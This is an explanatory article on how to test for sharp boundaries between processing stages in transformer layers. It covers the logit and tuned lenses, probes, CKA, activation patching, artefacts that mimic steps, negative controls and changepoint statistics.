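# What evidence would show a sharp boundary between processing stages inside a transformer

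## What does it mean to say that a transformer has a sharp boundary between two stages?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then processes these vectors in a fixed order. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts each position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's probabilities for the next token.

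Layers at different depths in a transformer appear to do different work, and researchers often group consecutive layers that do the same kind of work into stages. A boundary is the depth at which one stage gives way to the next. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed a widely cited scheme of four stages, but they call the boundaries approximate, allow that several stages may share a layer, and warn that single tokens may not follow the aggregate pattern. Some later papers describe the boundaries more firmly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites their work for layer behaviours that "change sharply in depth". *ShishuLM* (2025) gives the middle layers as 20–85% of depth and the later ones as 85–100%, and infers that attention might be redundant late in the network. An engineer who wants to remove attention from the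 later layers could use a sharp boundary as the cutoff, but would face a trade-off at every layer if the change were gradual.

### Why addition favours gradual change

A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l + 1) = h(l) + F(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position as it enters layer l, and F(l) is everything that layer l computes from its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

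Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, showed why this arrangement pushes a network towards small repeated improvements. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how bad the final prediction is. Let g(l) be the gradient of the loss at depth l, the direction in which a small change to the vector raises the loss fastest. If the updates are small, a first-order expansion gives

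final loss ≈ loss if the network stopped at layer i + sum of F(l) · g(l) over the layers from i onward

Each layer therefore contributes its own term to the sum, and training can make that term negative by pointing the layer's update against the gradient. The expression doesn't single out any depth, so training favors a small step that reduces the loss at every layer.

The 2017 paper tested this on image classifiers and found the predicted alignment in every block, most strongly in the later ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open 32-layer language model. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine between the two was at most 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but it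 means that at most a twentieth of an update's length lay along the gradient. The result supports refinement at all depths but leaves most of what each layer writes unexplained.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, is a second pressure toward spreading work over many layers. The blogger nostalgebraist made this point in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Suppose that the size of an update scales with the size of the weights behind it. One layer that makes a change of size D then adds about D² to the penalty, while n layers that each make a change of D/n add a total of about n × (D/n)² = D²/n. This is a heuristic, since nonlinear layers do not scale so neatly.

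None of this rules out stages. Each layer has its own weights, and the update rule does not require neighbouring updates to be similar. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that in two of their four image architectures, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, by up to twice its original length, and accuracy collapsed without them. Later blocks made small corrections. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports something similar in a transformer trained on synthetic data whose statistics the researchers controlled completely. The most deeply hidden structure of the data appeared in the middle of the network, and the latter half progressively refined the prediction. Stages and gradual refinement can therefore occur in the same model, but how abruptly one kind of processing changes to another remains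 an open question.

### The measuring tools

Researchers infer a boundary between stages by computing some quantity at every layer, plotting it against depth, and looking for a place where the curve bends or jumps. Most of these curves come from five tools.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's output matrix. This gives a next-token prediction at every layer. These predictions are meaningful only to the extent that the intermediate layer encodes tokens in the same coordinates as the last layer.

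The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for differences in coordinates between layers. For each layer, they train a matrix and an offset that convert the residual stream into the form the output matrix takes as input. They train these to match the model's own final distribution, so the training doesn't reward learning facts about the text that the model itself failed to capture.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict one chosen property from a layer's activations. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, gives the number of lines in a program as an example. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered at that layer, but not that the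 model uses it.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers instead of reading one. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from a set of inputs and compute how alike every pair of inputs is inside layer X, then do the same inside layer Y, and then compare the two tables. If X and Y also stand for the centred activation matrices, with one row per input, the linear version is

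CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves it unchanged. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind. In a map of every layer against every other, a run of mutually similar layers shows up as a bright block, and it is tempting to read the edge of the block as a boundary.

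Unlike the logit lens, which reads a model's internal state, activation patching intervenes on that state (*PatchLens*, 2026). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a typical run. The experimenter feeds the model "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then feeds it "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the activations at one layer with the saved ones. The experimenter then records how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this at every layer gives a curve. Over many pairs of prompts, one can plot the flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose answer switches to the other run's answer. The result applies only to the difference between the two prompts, and only to the kind of prompts the experimenter chose.

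### Four parts of the claim

Suppose that someone reports a sharp boundary at layer 17. That sentence makes four assertions, and they need separate evidence.

A sharp boundary between two stages requires that some quantity differ between the earlier and later layers by more than the noise. This is usually easy to show. For instance, tuned lens predictions fit the text better with each successive layer, as expected in any network whose layers do useful work.

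A transformer has a sharp boundary between two stages if the change from one to the other is concentrated at a particular place in its layers. A plotted curve can mislead here because any steadily rising curve, even a straight line, crosses its halfway mark somewhere. A halfway mark at layer 17 is evidence of a boundary there only if a curve with a concentrated change fits the data better than one without.

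A transformer has a sharp boundary between two stages if the quantity that distinguishes them changes over only a few layers. The natural measure is the transition width, the number of layers over which the quantity goes from 10% to 90% of its total change. A narrow transition is easy to confuse with a precisely located one. Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty about where the middle of a transition lies, but it doesn't make the transition narrower. With enough prompts, an experimenter could locate the centre of a transition to within a tenth of a layer even if the transition were 13 layers wide.

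Claiming a sharp boundary also means claiming that the kind of processing changes there, which no single measured number can establish. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), a course overview, summarises work on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions along which a layer's representations vary. This number peaks in the middle layers of language models, and the overview calls the peak a distinct phase change. But a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension doesn't show that the layers do two kinds of work. The researchers who found the peak also ran probes, and saw that surface features of the text became harder to recover during the peak while syntactic and semantic features became easier. That is better evidence, although it still describes what the representations contain and not what operation the layers perform.

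### Sharpness as a number

A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, separates location from width. Let y(l) be the measured quantity at layer l:

y(l) = a + b / (1 + exp(−(l − t)/w))

The quantity starts near a and ends near a + b. Half of the change has happened by depth t, and the scale w sets how gradual the change is. The curve reaches 10% of its change at t − w ln 9 and 90% at t + w ln 9, so the transition width is 2w ln 9, or about 4.4w layers. A width of one layer therefore requires w of about 0.23. Here, "sharp" means a width of about one layer on individual prompts, so an average over prompts does not qualify just because its midpoint is well determined.

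However, layers come in whole numbers. The table gives the percentage of its total change that the curve has completed at each of the four layers nearest the boundary, if t is exactly halfway between two layers.

| Scale w | Transition width (layers) | Second layer before | Last layer before | First layer after | Second layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
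| 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 10.2% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 18.2% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 13.2 | 37.8% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 62.2% |

Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers, so there are 32 layer outputs to measure. If its transition were one layer wide, about thirty of those measurements would lie on the flat parts of the curve, where they determine the heights a and b but give almost no information about the width w. The estimate of w would depend on the other one or two. Suppose the measurement is 20% at one layer, close to 0% at the layer before and close to 100% at the layer after. A curve with w = 0.05 centred 0.07 layers past the middle layer passes through the 20% point, as does a curve with w = 0.23 centred 0.32 layers past it. The two curves differ by only about five percentage points at the next layer, so modest noise would hide the difference.

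A study can therefore usually only put an upper limit on w. It can show that a transition takes no more than about a layer, but not whether it takes a whole layer or a tenth of one, a distinction that means little in a network made of whole layers. A transition can also be too wide to measure well. At w = 5, the rise spans 22 of the 32 layers and the flat parts fall largely outside the network, so a slow rise with a large total change looks much like a faster rise with a smaller one.

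Using more prompts reduces the noise at each layer but doesn't add layers to measure. Reading the residual stream between the attention and MLP sublayers would double the number of measurement points in GPT-2 or Llama models. Lad and colleagues note that the two sublayers run in parallel in Pythia, so this does not work there. Deeper models help somewhat, and the GPT-2 models in their study range from 12 to 48 layers. Even then, the readings are not independent, because each layer's vector contains the previous one, and an odd value at one layer tends to carry over into the next.

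### Explanations that compete with a boundary

An abrupt-looking curve can arise in several ways that involve no boundary in the model, and evidence for a boundary has to exclude them.

The simplest alternative to a sharp boundary is gradual change across all the layers, with the apparent boundary marking only the steepest or the middle part of a long slope. We would expect gradual change by default because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues also found that deleting any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely worsened its predictions, as we would expect if neighbouring layers do overlapping work. Transitions that span several layers on individual prompts would support this explanation.

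The switch between stages could also be abrupt for each prompt but happen at different depths for different prompts, in which case the model would have no boundary at a fixed layer. In *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 often had roughly its final prediction by the middle layers, but when the text called for a repeat of the word "plasma", the correct token appeared only in the last few. Belrose and colleagues measured the depth after which the top prediction stops changing and found that it varied from token to token within one paragraph. Averaging over such switches produces a smooth curve, and hardly any prompts may actually switch at its midpoint.

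The measuring tool may also create the jump. On a passage run through GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced sensible ones from earlier layers. In Pythia 12B, a map of how similarly the layers' activations vary shows a break at layer 4, caused by two outlier dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues removed those dimensions, the map changed smoothly with depth. The choice of score can also affect the size of the jump. *interpreting GPT* initially reported a discontinuous jump after the first layer of GPT-2, comparing each layer with the final output using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Readers pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance. When the layers were compared with the input instead, the jump remained but was far smaller, and nostalgebraist added a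 note calling the original picture misleading.

Finally, one quantity may change abruptly, on every prompt and by every reasonable measure, while the processing stays the same. Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at borderline images, whose classification would become correct or incorrect if a probability shifted by less than 10%. The next block corrected a large share of them, although accuracy and loss over the whole dataset hardly changed across the top blocks. A plot of correct answers on the borderline images alone would show a step at that block, even though it made the same kind of small correction as the blocks around it. To avoid mistaking such a step for a stage boundary, we would have to compare what the layers on either side of it compute. Finding a narrower transition or estimating t more precisely would not be enough.

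## How can gradual processing look as if it had a boundary?

Gradual processing looks abrupt when the plotted quantity barely responds until the underlying change reaches a threshold. Averaging over prompts causes the opposite error, because sharp changes at different depths merge into a slope.

### How a threshold creates a step

Suppose we use the logit lens to read a prediction after every layer for one prompt. Let p be the probability that a layer's prediction gives to the model's final answer. The log-odds of that answer are ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals zero when p is one half. Suppose the log-odds rise by exactly 1 per layer, from −10 at layer 10 to +10 at layer 30, and a single rival token holds the rest of the probability.

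| Layer | Log-odds of the answer | Probability of the answer | Top-ranked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0.00005 | rival |
| 14 | −6 | 0.002 | rival |
| 16 | −4 | 0.02 | rival |
| 18 | −2 | 0.12 | rival |
| 19 | −1 | 0.27 | rival |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 21 | +1 | 0.73 | answer |
| 22 | +2 | 0.88 | answer |
| 24 | +4 | 0.98 | answer |
| 30 | +10 | 0.99995 | answer |

Each layer changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 in four layers, and the top-ranked token changes at a single layer. The transition is 16 layers wide in log-odds and 4.4 layers wide in probability. A plot of the top-ranked token alone would suggest a sharp boundary at layer 20, even though the model's processing doesn't change there.

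The S-shape comes from the softmax, the function that turns the model's raw scores for tokens (logits) into probabilities. The model applies it only after the last layer, but the logit lens applies it at every layer. If the log-odds rise by s per layer, the probability has a transition width of 4.4/s layers. A steady rise of 4.4 per layer would therefore meet the one-layer standard for sharpness.

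Patching experiments have the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. In the table, layers 15 and 16 together add 1.6 points, and layers 19 and 20 add 38. One of their curves rises modestly around layer 17 when they plot the logit difference (the answer's logit minus a rival's), but jumps when they plot probability. The choice of scale also affects which token positions seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared how strongly patching effects in GPT-2 XL concentrate on the last token of a prompt's subject. With one method of corrupting the prompt, the concentration ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

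Plotting log-odds or logit differences beside the probabilities helps show whether a jump comes from the softmax. If the jump appears only in the probabilities, the softmax is enough to explain it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which patched the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model layer by layer, gives reasons to use both kinds of measure. Logits measure roughly what each component adds to the residual stream, while probabilities show how a token compares with the rest of the vocabulary. Log-odds can also mislead, since a rise in probability from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred thousand adds 6.9 to them but makes no practical difference to the output. A logit difference can also grow because the competing token's logit fell, even if the answer's logit did not rise.

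Accuracy and flip rate also depend on a threshold. If every prompt followed the table, accuracy would go from 0% to 100% at layer 20, and a larger sample or a narrower bootstrap interval would not reveal the underlying steady rise.

### How averaging hides a step

In another example, each of a thousand prompts steps from 0 to 1 within one layer. A hundred of them step between layers 10 and 11, another hundred between layers 11 and 12, and so on up to layers 19 and 20. The mean therefore rises in a straight line, by 0.1 per layer, from 0 at layer 10 to 1 at layer 20. Its transition width is 8 layers, although each prompt's transition takes only one.

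A thousand prompts that all rose slowly together would give the same mean as prompts that each step from 0 to 1, but with less spread across prompts. At layer 15, where both groups average 0.5, the prompts that rise together all sit near 0.5, while those that step are split evenly between 0 and 1. The stepping prompts therefore have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for values in that range.

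The mean curve carries surprisingly little information about the width of individual transitions. If all prompts share one curve shape and differ only in where it is centred, then

(spread of the mean curve)² = (spread of one prompt's curve)² + (spread of the centres)²

where each spread is a standard deviation in layers. Centres distributed evenly over ten layers have a spread of 2.9. A width of one layer on each prompt then gives the mean curve a spread of 2.92, and a width of 4.4 layers gives 3.41. More than quadrupling the width of every individual transition stretches the mean curve by only 17%.

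Plotting a separate curve for each prompt reveals this error, provided that the curves show a continuous quantity. The top-ranked token on a single prompt can change only in a step, so per-prompt flips at scattered layers are equally consistent with sharp and with gradual processing. Aligning the curves at their largest jumps and then averaging them produces a step even in data that have none, because noise gives every curve a largest jump somewhere.

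Patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, suggest that the centres can lie far apart. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to an input token, restores the clean residual stream at one layer and token position, and measures how much of the correct next token's probability returns. Restoring the noised token's position helps at early layers, while restoring the final position helps at later layers. The switch occurs at roughly the depth where attention moves the relevant information from the first position to the second.

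The depth of the transfer varied with the type of prompt. For strings that the model completes by rote, such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi, it was centred around layers 7–13. For stock English phrases, such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", it was at roughly layers 15–22, and for facts, such as the capital of Wales, it was at layers 25–35. On one prompt, ".co.", the transfer was fairly sharp. Pooling all the prompts would make the transfer look spread over more than half of the network, while testing only facts would suggest a boundary near layer 30.

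This study was small, with about 40 prompts. The factual prompts tended to have more words between the noised token and the end of the prompt, and they were harder for the model. Spot checks suggested that distance mattered little, but did not settle whether difficulty did. The curves also used probabilities, and stronger noise tended to make the curves look sharper. The differences in average depth are therefore better evidence than the apparent width of any one transition.

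### Steps in the output that form gradually over layers

A model can respond in a step to a smooth change in its activations even though no single layer creates the step. The experiments in *Activation Plateaus* (2025) show this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They start from two texts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The experimenter records the activations for both near the start of the network, moves from one to the other in small increments, and patches each intermediate version back into the model. If A and B are the outputs for the two original texts and x is the output for the blend, the relative distance from A is

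d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

For some pairs of texts, d rises steadily along the path. For others, it stays near 0, then jumps to near 1 and stays there. The post calls the flat parts plateaus.

The experimenter measured d after each layer, instead of only at the output, and found that each layer made the flat parts a little flatter and the jump between them a little steeper. The next test moved the patch and the measurement through the network together, keeping the same number of layers between them. Plateaus appeared wherever the patch went in, and were somewhat stronger in early layers. Putting more layers between the patch and the measurement always made the plateaus sharper. Freezing the outputs of the MLP sublayers removed the plateaus, while freezing those of the attention sublayers had little effect.

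The proposed mechanism is that small amplifications multiply across layers. If every layer stretched differences near the jump by the same factor of 1.2, ten layers would stretch them about sixfold and thirty-five layers nearly 600-fold. The jump separates two groups of inputs, and its steepness is not evidence for or against a boundary between groups of layers.

A patching curve can show a sharp step even when processing is gradual. Suppose the final token's share of the information about the answer grows smoothly with depth, and an experimenter patches that position at one layer after another. The output may barely change until the patch carries enough information, and then jump. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) found similar regions in the residual stream, within which the output hardly changes, and reported that their edges sharpened during training. A better-trained model could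 therefore produce a steeper patching curve even if its layers divided the work no more sharply. Patching in blends of the original and replacement activations, as well as full replacements, would show whether the output changes in proportion to the patch.

### What each tool can add

The logit lens can show a jump when a model changes coordinates late. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with the output matrix. A model could compute an answer over twenty layers and then rotate it into the output's coordinates over the next two. The logit lens would show almost nothing until the rotation, when the answer would suddenly appear. The mismatch can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared how often the logit lens and the final layer predicted each token on average, and found a divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers.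 On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Repeating the measurement with the tuned lens shows which parts of a curve remain after the correction. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports both measurements for a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens, and divides the network into a scaffold phase and a decision phase. Under the tuned lens, the share of tokens predicted correctly grows by 1.5 percentage points per layer in the scaffold phase and 5.3 in the decision phase. After the first layer, this share is 3.0% under the logit lens and 9.0% under the tuned lens, and it ends at 39.0% under both. By interpolation, the correction moves the midpoint of the rise about 0.8 layers earlier and leaves the transition width near six layers, half of the network.

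So the faster growth in later layers is not an artefact of the logit lens, but the average curve is far from sharp. Individual tokens could still switch abruptly at different depths. The paper reports the layer at which each token's prediction first becomes correct, and no layer accounts for more than 6.2% of tokens. That spread fits abrupt switches, but it also fits slow rises. A prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first, and slow rises can reach that point at different layers.

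*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the tuned lens recovers what the model is likely to predict, which may differ from what the layer is computing. A smooth tuned-lens curve could therefore hide an abrupt change in some intermediate step. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether training the lens's correction introduces the patterns that researchers then find in early layers, and concluded that the early predictions reflected information in those layers.

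Probe accuracy can jump at a layer that makes a property easy to read, even if no later layer uses that property. Researchers can test for this by removing the directions the probe relies on and checking whether the model's output changes. Accuracy also doesn't reflect gradual improvement below the decision threshold, so studies should report the probe's loss as well, just as they should report log-odds along with probabilities.

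CKA maps can show a block because of a handful of extreme inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported such blocks in large image networks and linked them to the first principal component, the single direction along which a layer's activations vary most. The arithmetic of CKA explains why this direction matters so much. The formula multiplies the variances of the two layers' components, so a large component counts far beyond its share of the variance. Imagine two layers that share one component with variance 100 and have 99 other components each, with variance 1, that are completely unrelated between the layers. Then

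CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 99 × 1²) = 0.99

The score is nearly perfect even though almost half of the variance in each layer is unrelated to the other layer. The 2020 paper also noted that each layer inside a block still computes a nonlinear transformation of its input.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the shared component to a few images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one image classifier and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different training seed. Excluding the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three training runs examined, and excluding 1% was enough in one of them. The edge of the block marked the layers where the network reacted strongly to plain backgrounds.

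Language models can produce false blocks in a similar way. Some have massive activations, which are extremely large single values at very few tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge at one identifiable layer and that the affected token's state then stays nearly constant across layers. A CKA map could show a sharp block starting at that layer. The change would be real and abrupt, but it would affect only a few tokens and might leave the processing of all the others unchanged.

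To check whether extreme values create the apparent boundary, researchers can recompute the map without them. *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, does this by dropping the 1% of dimensions with the largest average activations. Researchers may also need to drop tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which are dimensions with large values across most tokens, and finds no overlap between the two in LLaMA2-7B and 13B.

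### Negative controls

A negative control is a run of the whole analysis on something that should have no boundary. If the analysis finds one anyway, the original finding is no longer good evidence of a boundary.

An untrained network is a natural choice, because it has the same architecture and no learned stages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses in a dead fish, turns this control into a statistical test. The researcher computes some score T on the trained network, repeats the analysis on B networks with random weights, and calculates

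p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

The paper applied this to probes on BERT, a 12-layer language model, with 100 random networks for comparison. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The other layers still contained part-of-speech information, but much of it came from the token embeddings and remained even after passing through random layers.

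A significance test applies a threshold, so a gradual rise in accuracy can look like a boundary at the layer where it crosses that threshold. The part-of-speech result could therefore easily be misread as a stage with two boundaries. The sentiment probes show how this could happen, because their advantage over random networks grew with depth without reaching significance. A test for a boundary should instead use a score that measures how abrupt the change is, such as the largest one-layer jump or the improvement from fitting a changepoint. If 3 of 100 random networks had a larger jump than the trained one, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

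Passing this test shows that training produced the pattern, but training can produce gradual patterns too. The paper calls correcting such artefacts a low bar. Failing the test is more informative. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that popular measures of how understandable a model's features are did not separate trained from untrained networks. It suggests that random layers may preserve or amplify structure already present in the text.

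Feeding shuffled text to a trained network removes most of the grammar and meaning from the input without changing the network. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which reported the mid-network peak in intrinsic dimension, tested both shuffled text and untrained models. The peak was much smaller for shuffled text and absent in untrained models. This is good evidence that the peak depends on learned processing of language, but it doesn't show that the peak has sharp edges. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) computed the dimension from the tokens within a prompt and found a peak for shuffled prompts too, with a higher dimension than for the originals. The effect of shuffling evidently depends on how the dimension is measured, so researchers should choose the measure and predict the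 direction of the effect before running the control.

One control shuffles the measured values across layers, without changing the model, before searching for a boundary. A procedure that finds equally convincing boundaries in the shuffled data is useless. But the control is too weak to distinguish a step from a slope, because nearly any smooth trend would pass it. For example, if the values for 32 layers rise in a straight line from 0 to 31, the average of the last 16 exceeds that of the first 16 by 16. Random reordering gives differences centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the straight line lies 4.8 standard deviations out and appears to have a highly significant boundary at its midpoint.

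*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) ran models for tabular data with their layers in a different order, and average accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This shows that the learned order matters, but order would also matter in a gradual process, so the drop doesn't by itself show a sharp boundary.

For probes, shuffling the labels is more useful, provided that every layer gets the same shuffled labels. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses this method to find the depth at which a probe starts to beat chance. Each shuffle gives a full curve of chance results across the layers, in which neighbouring layers resemble each other as they do in the real curve. Shuffling separately at each layer would destroy that resemblance and make long runs of chance successes look rarer than they are. In the paper's synthetic tests, requiring three consecutive layers above the threshold still allowed a severe false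 alarm early in the network, so the paper requires five.

The threshold also has to vary with depth. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of results expected from shuffled data widened with depth in some models and narrowed in another. The width of this range tracked the number of directions the activations occupied at each layer. With one threshold for all layers, a model whose range widens could appear to enter a new stage late in the network only because chance results vary more there.

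## How is a boundary layer estimated, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Researchers usually estimate a boundary layer by fitting a step to the layerwise curve, with one constant level before the boundary and another after it. The fit returns a layer for any curve, even a straight line, so it cannot by itself show that a boundary exists. They also need to compare the step with smoother curves and estimate how much the layer would change with other prompts.

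### Fitting a step

Take n layers with measured values y(1), …, y(n), and choose a split after layer k. Let A be the mean of the values up to layer k and B the mean of the values after it. The squared error of the step is

SSE(k) = sum of (y(l) − A)² over l ≤ k, plus sum of (y(l) − B)² over l > k

We compute the error for every split k from 1 to n − 1, and the split with the smallest error is the estimated changepoint. A 32-layer model has 31 possible splits.

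Some split always has the smallest error, so the procedure never reports that there is no boundary. A straight ramp shows how good the fit can look when the change is entirely gradual. The variance of a ramp is proportional to the square of its length. Splitting it at a fraction f of its length leaves two shorter ramps, which together keep a share f³ + (1 − f)³ of the original squared error. The step explains the rest:

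1 − f³ − (1 − f)³ = 3f(1 − f)

The best step, at f = ½, explains 75% of the variance of a perfectly straight line. The table shows the share of variance that the best step explains for noise-free logistic curves centred in a 32-layer model.

| Curve | Transition width (layers) | Variance explained by the best step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24.8 | 75% |
| Logistic, w = 3 | 13.2 | 88% |
| Logistic, w = 1 | 4.4 | 96% |
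| Logistic, w = 0.23 | 1.0 | 99.8% |

A step explains 88% of the variance even when the transition is 13 layers wide, so a fit that good is not strong support for a sharp boundary.

More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) introduced a method that searches many random stretches of a series for changepoints, and tested it on data containing straight slopes. The method reported almost no changepoints on very shallow slopes, but it reported false ones on steeper slopes, usually towards the middle.

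The choice of fitting rule can also change the estimate substantially. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two changepoint methods to curves of a language model's grammatical preferences. Their curves run over training steps instead of layers, but the statistical methods are the same. For nine kinds of sentence that the model learned late, the two methods gave average changepoints of step 20,367 and step 6,994, out of 30,800 steps. For one type of ellipsis, the estimates were steps 30,000 and 8,200.

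The methods respond to different things, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The first picks the split with the largest difference between the two means, while the second also reacts to changes in spread. But the first rule has a weakness of its own. On a straight ramp, the difference between the means is the same at every split, so noise decides the winner, and the means are noisiest when one segment is very short. This pulls the estimate towards the ends of the series. Least squares avoids the problem because minimising SSE(k) is equivalent to maximising

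k(n − k)/n × (B − A)²

and the first factor gives less weight to splits near the ends. It pulls the estimate towards the middle instead. Researchers who report a boundary should at least say which rule they used and whether another rule gives the same layer.

### Comparing the step with smoother curves

A step is credible only if it fits the data better than curves without one. Three alternatives cover most of the plausible cases. A straight line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. A piecewise-linear curve with one bend has four, and describes a process that speeds up or slows down at some layer without jumping. The logistic curve also has four: its two heights, its midpoint t and its scale w. The step has three, including the location of the split.

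A curve with more adjustable numbers fits better even when it is wrong, so the comparison needs a penalty. One common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n ln(SSE / n) + p ln n

where p is the number of adjustable numbers and a lower score is better. Suppose that a quantity rises by 1 per layer over 32 layers, with independent noise of standard deviation 3. A straight line leaves a mean squared error of about 9, and the best step leaves about 30. The first term then favours the line by 39 points and the penalty adds another 3.5, so the step loses badly.

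Telling a step from a narrow logistic curve is harder. Suppose the true curve is logistic with w = 0.5, which makes the transition 2.2 layers wide. If the noise at each layer is 5% of the total rise, the logistic curve beats the step by about 28 BIC points. At 20% noise, the logistic curve's better fit no longer outweighs the penalty for its extra parameter, and the step gets a slightly better BIC even though it is wrong. A win for the step may therefore mean only that the data are too noisy to show the transition's width.

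Fitting the logistic curve and reporting the range of w that the data allow is more informative. If the data allow only w below about 0.23, the transition meets the one-layer standard. If they allow anything from 0.1 to 3, the step fit has established very little.

Cross-validation, a common alternative to a penalty, fits each curve to some of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. It works poorly here if the held-out data are layers. *Cross-validation for change-point regression* (2021) shows that scoring by squared error can systematically produce too many or too few changepoints, even in simple settings where the changes are easy to detect. The paper studies a version that fits odd-numbered and even-numbered observations separately. In a transformer with a jump between layers 16 and 17, a fit to the odd layers can only narrow the jump to somewhere between layers 15 and 17. If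 the fit puts layer 16 on the wrong side, the error at that layer is as large as the jump and can outweigh the errors at all the other layers.

Holding out prompts avoids this, because every layer then appears in both halves of the data. But no real curve follows a step or a logistic exactly. Some layers deviate from the fitted curve on every prompt, so adding prompts makes these deviations clearer instead of averaging them out. With enough prompts, every simple curve fails an exact test of fit, so it is more useful to report which curve fits best and how wide a transition it implies.

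### Allowing for the search and for dependence between layers

Picking the best of 31 splits and then testing for a difference between its two sides, as though the split had been chosen in advance, produces too many false alarms. If the 31 possible tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold by chance 80% of the time. They overlap heavily, so the true false-alarm rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%. To account for the search, the researcher has to repeat it on data without a boundary and compare the best splits found there with the best split in the real data.

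Dependence between layers makes false alarms even more likely. If the curve is slightly above its trend at one layer, it will probably be above it at the next. The simplest model of this is first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each deviation equals φ times the previous one plus independent noise. When φ is near 1, the curve stays above its trend for many layers and then below it for many more, and a step can fit that pattern well. When φ is 0.5, an average over 32 layers is only about as precise as an average over 11 independent measurements.

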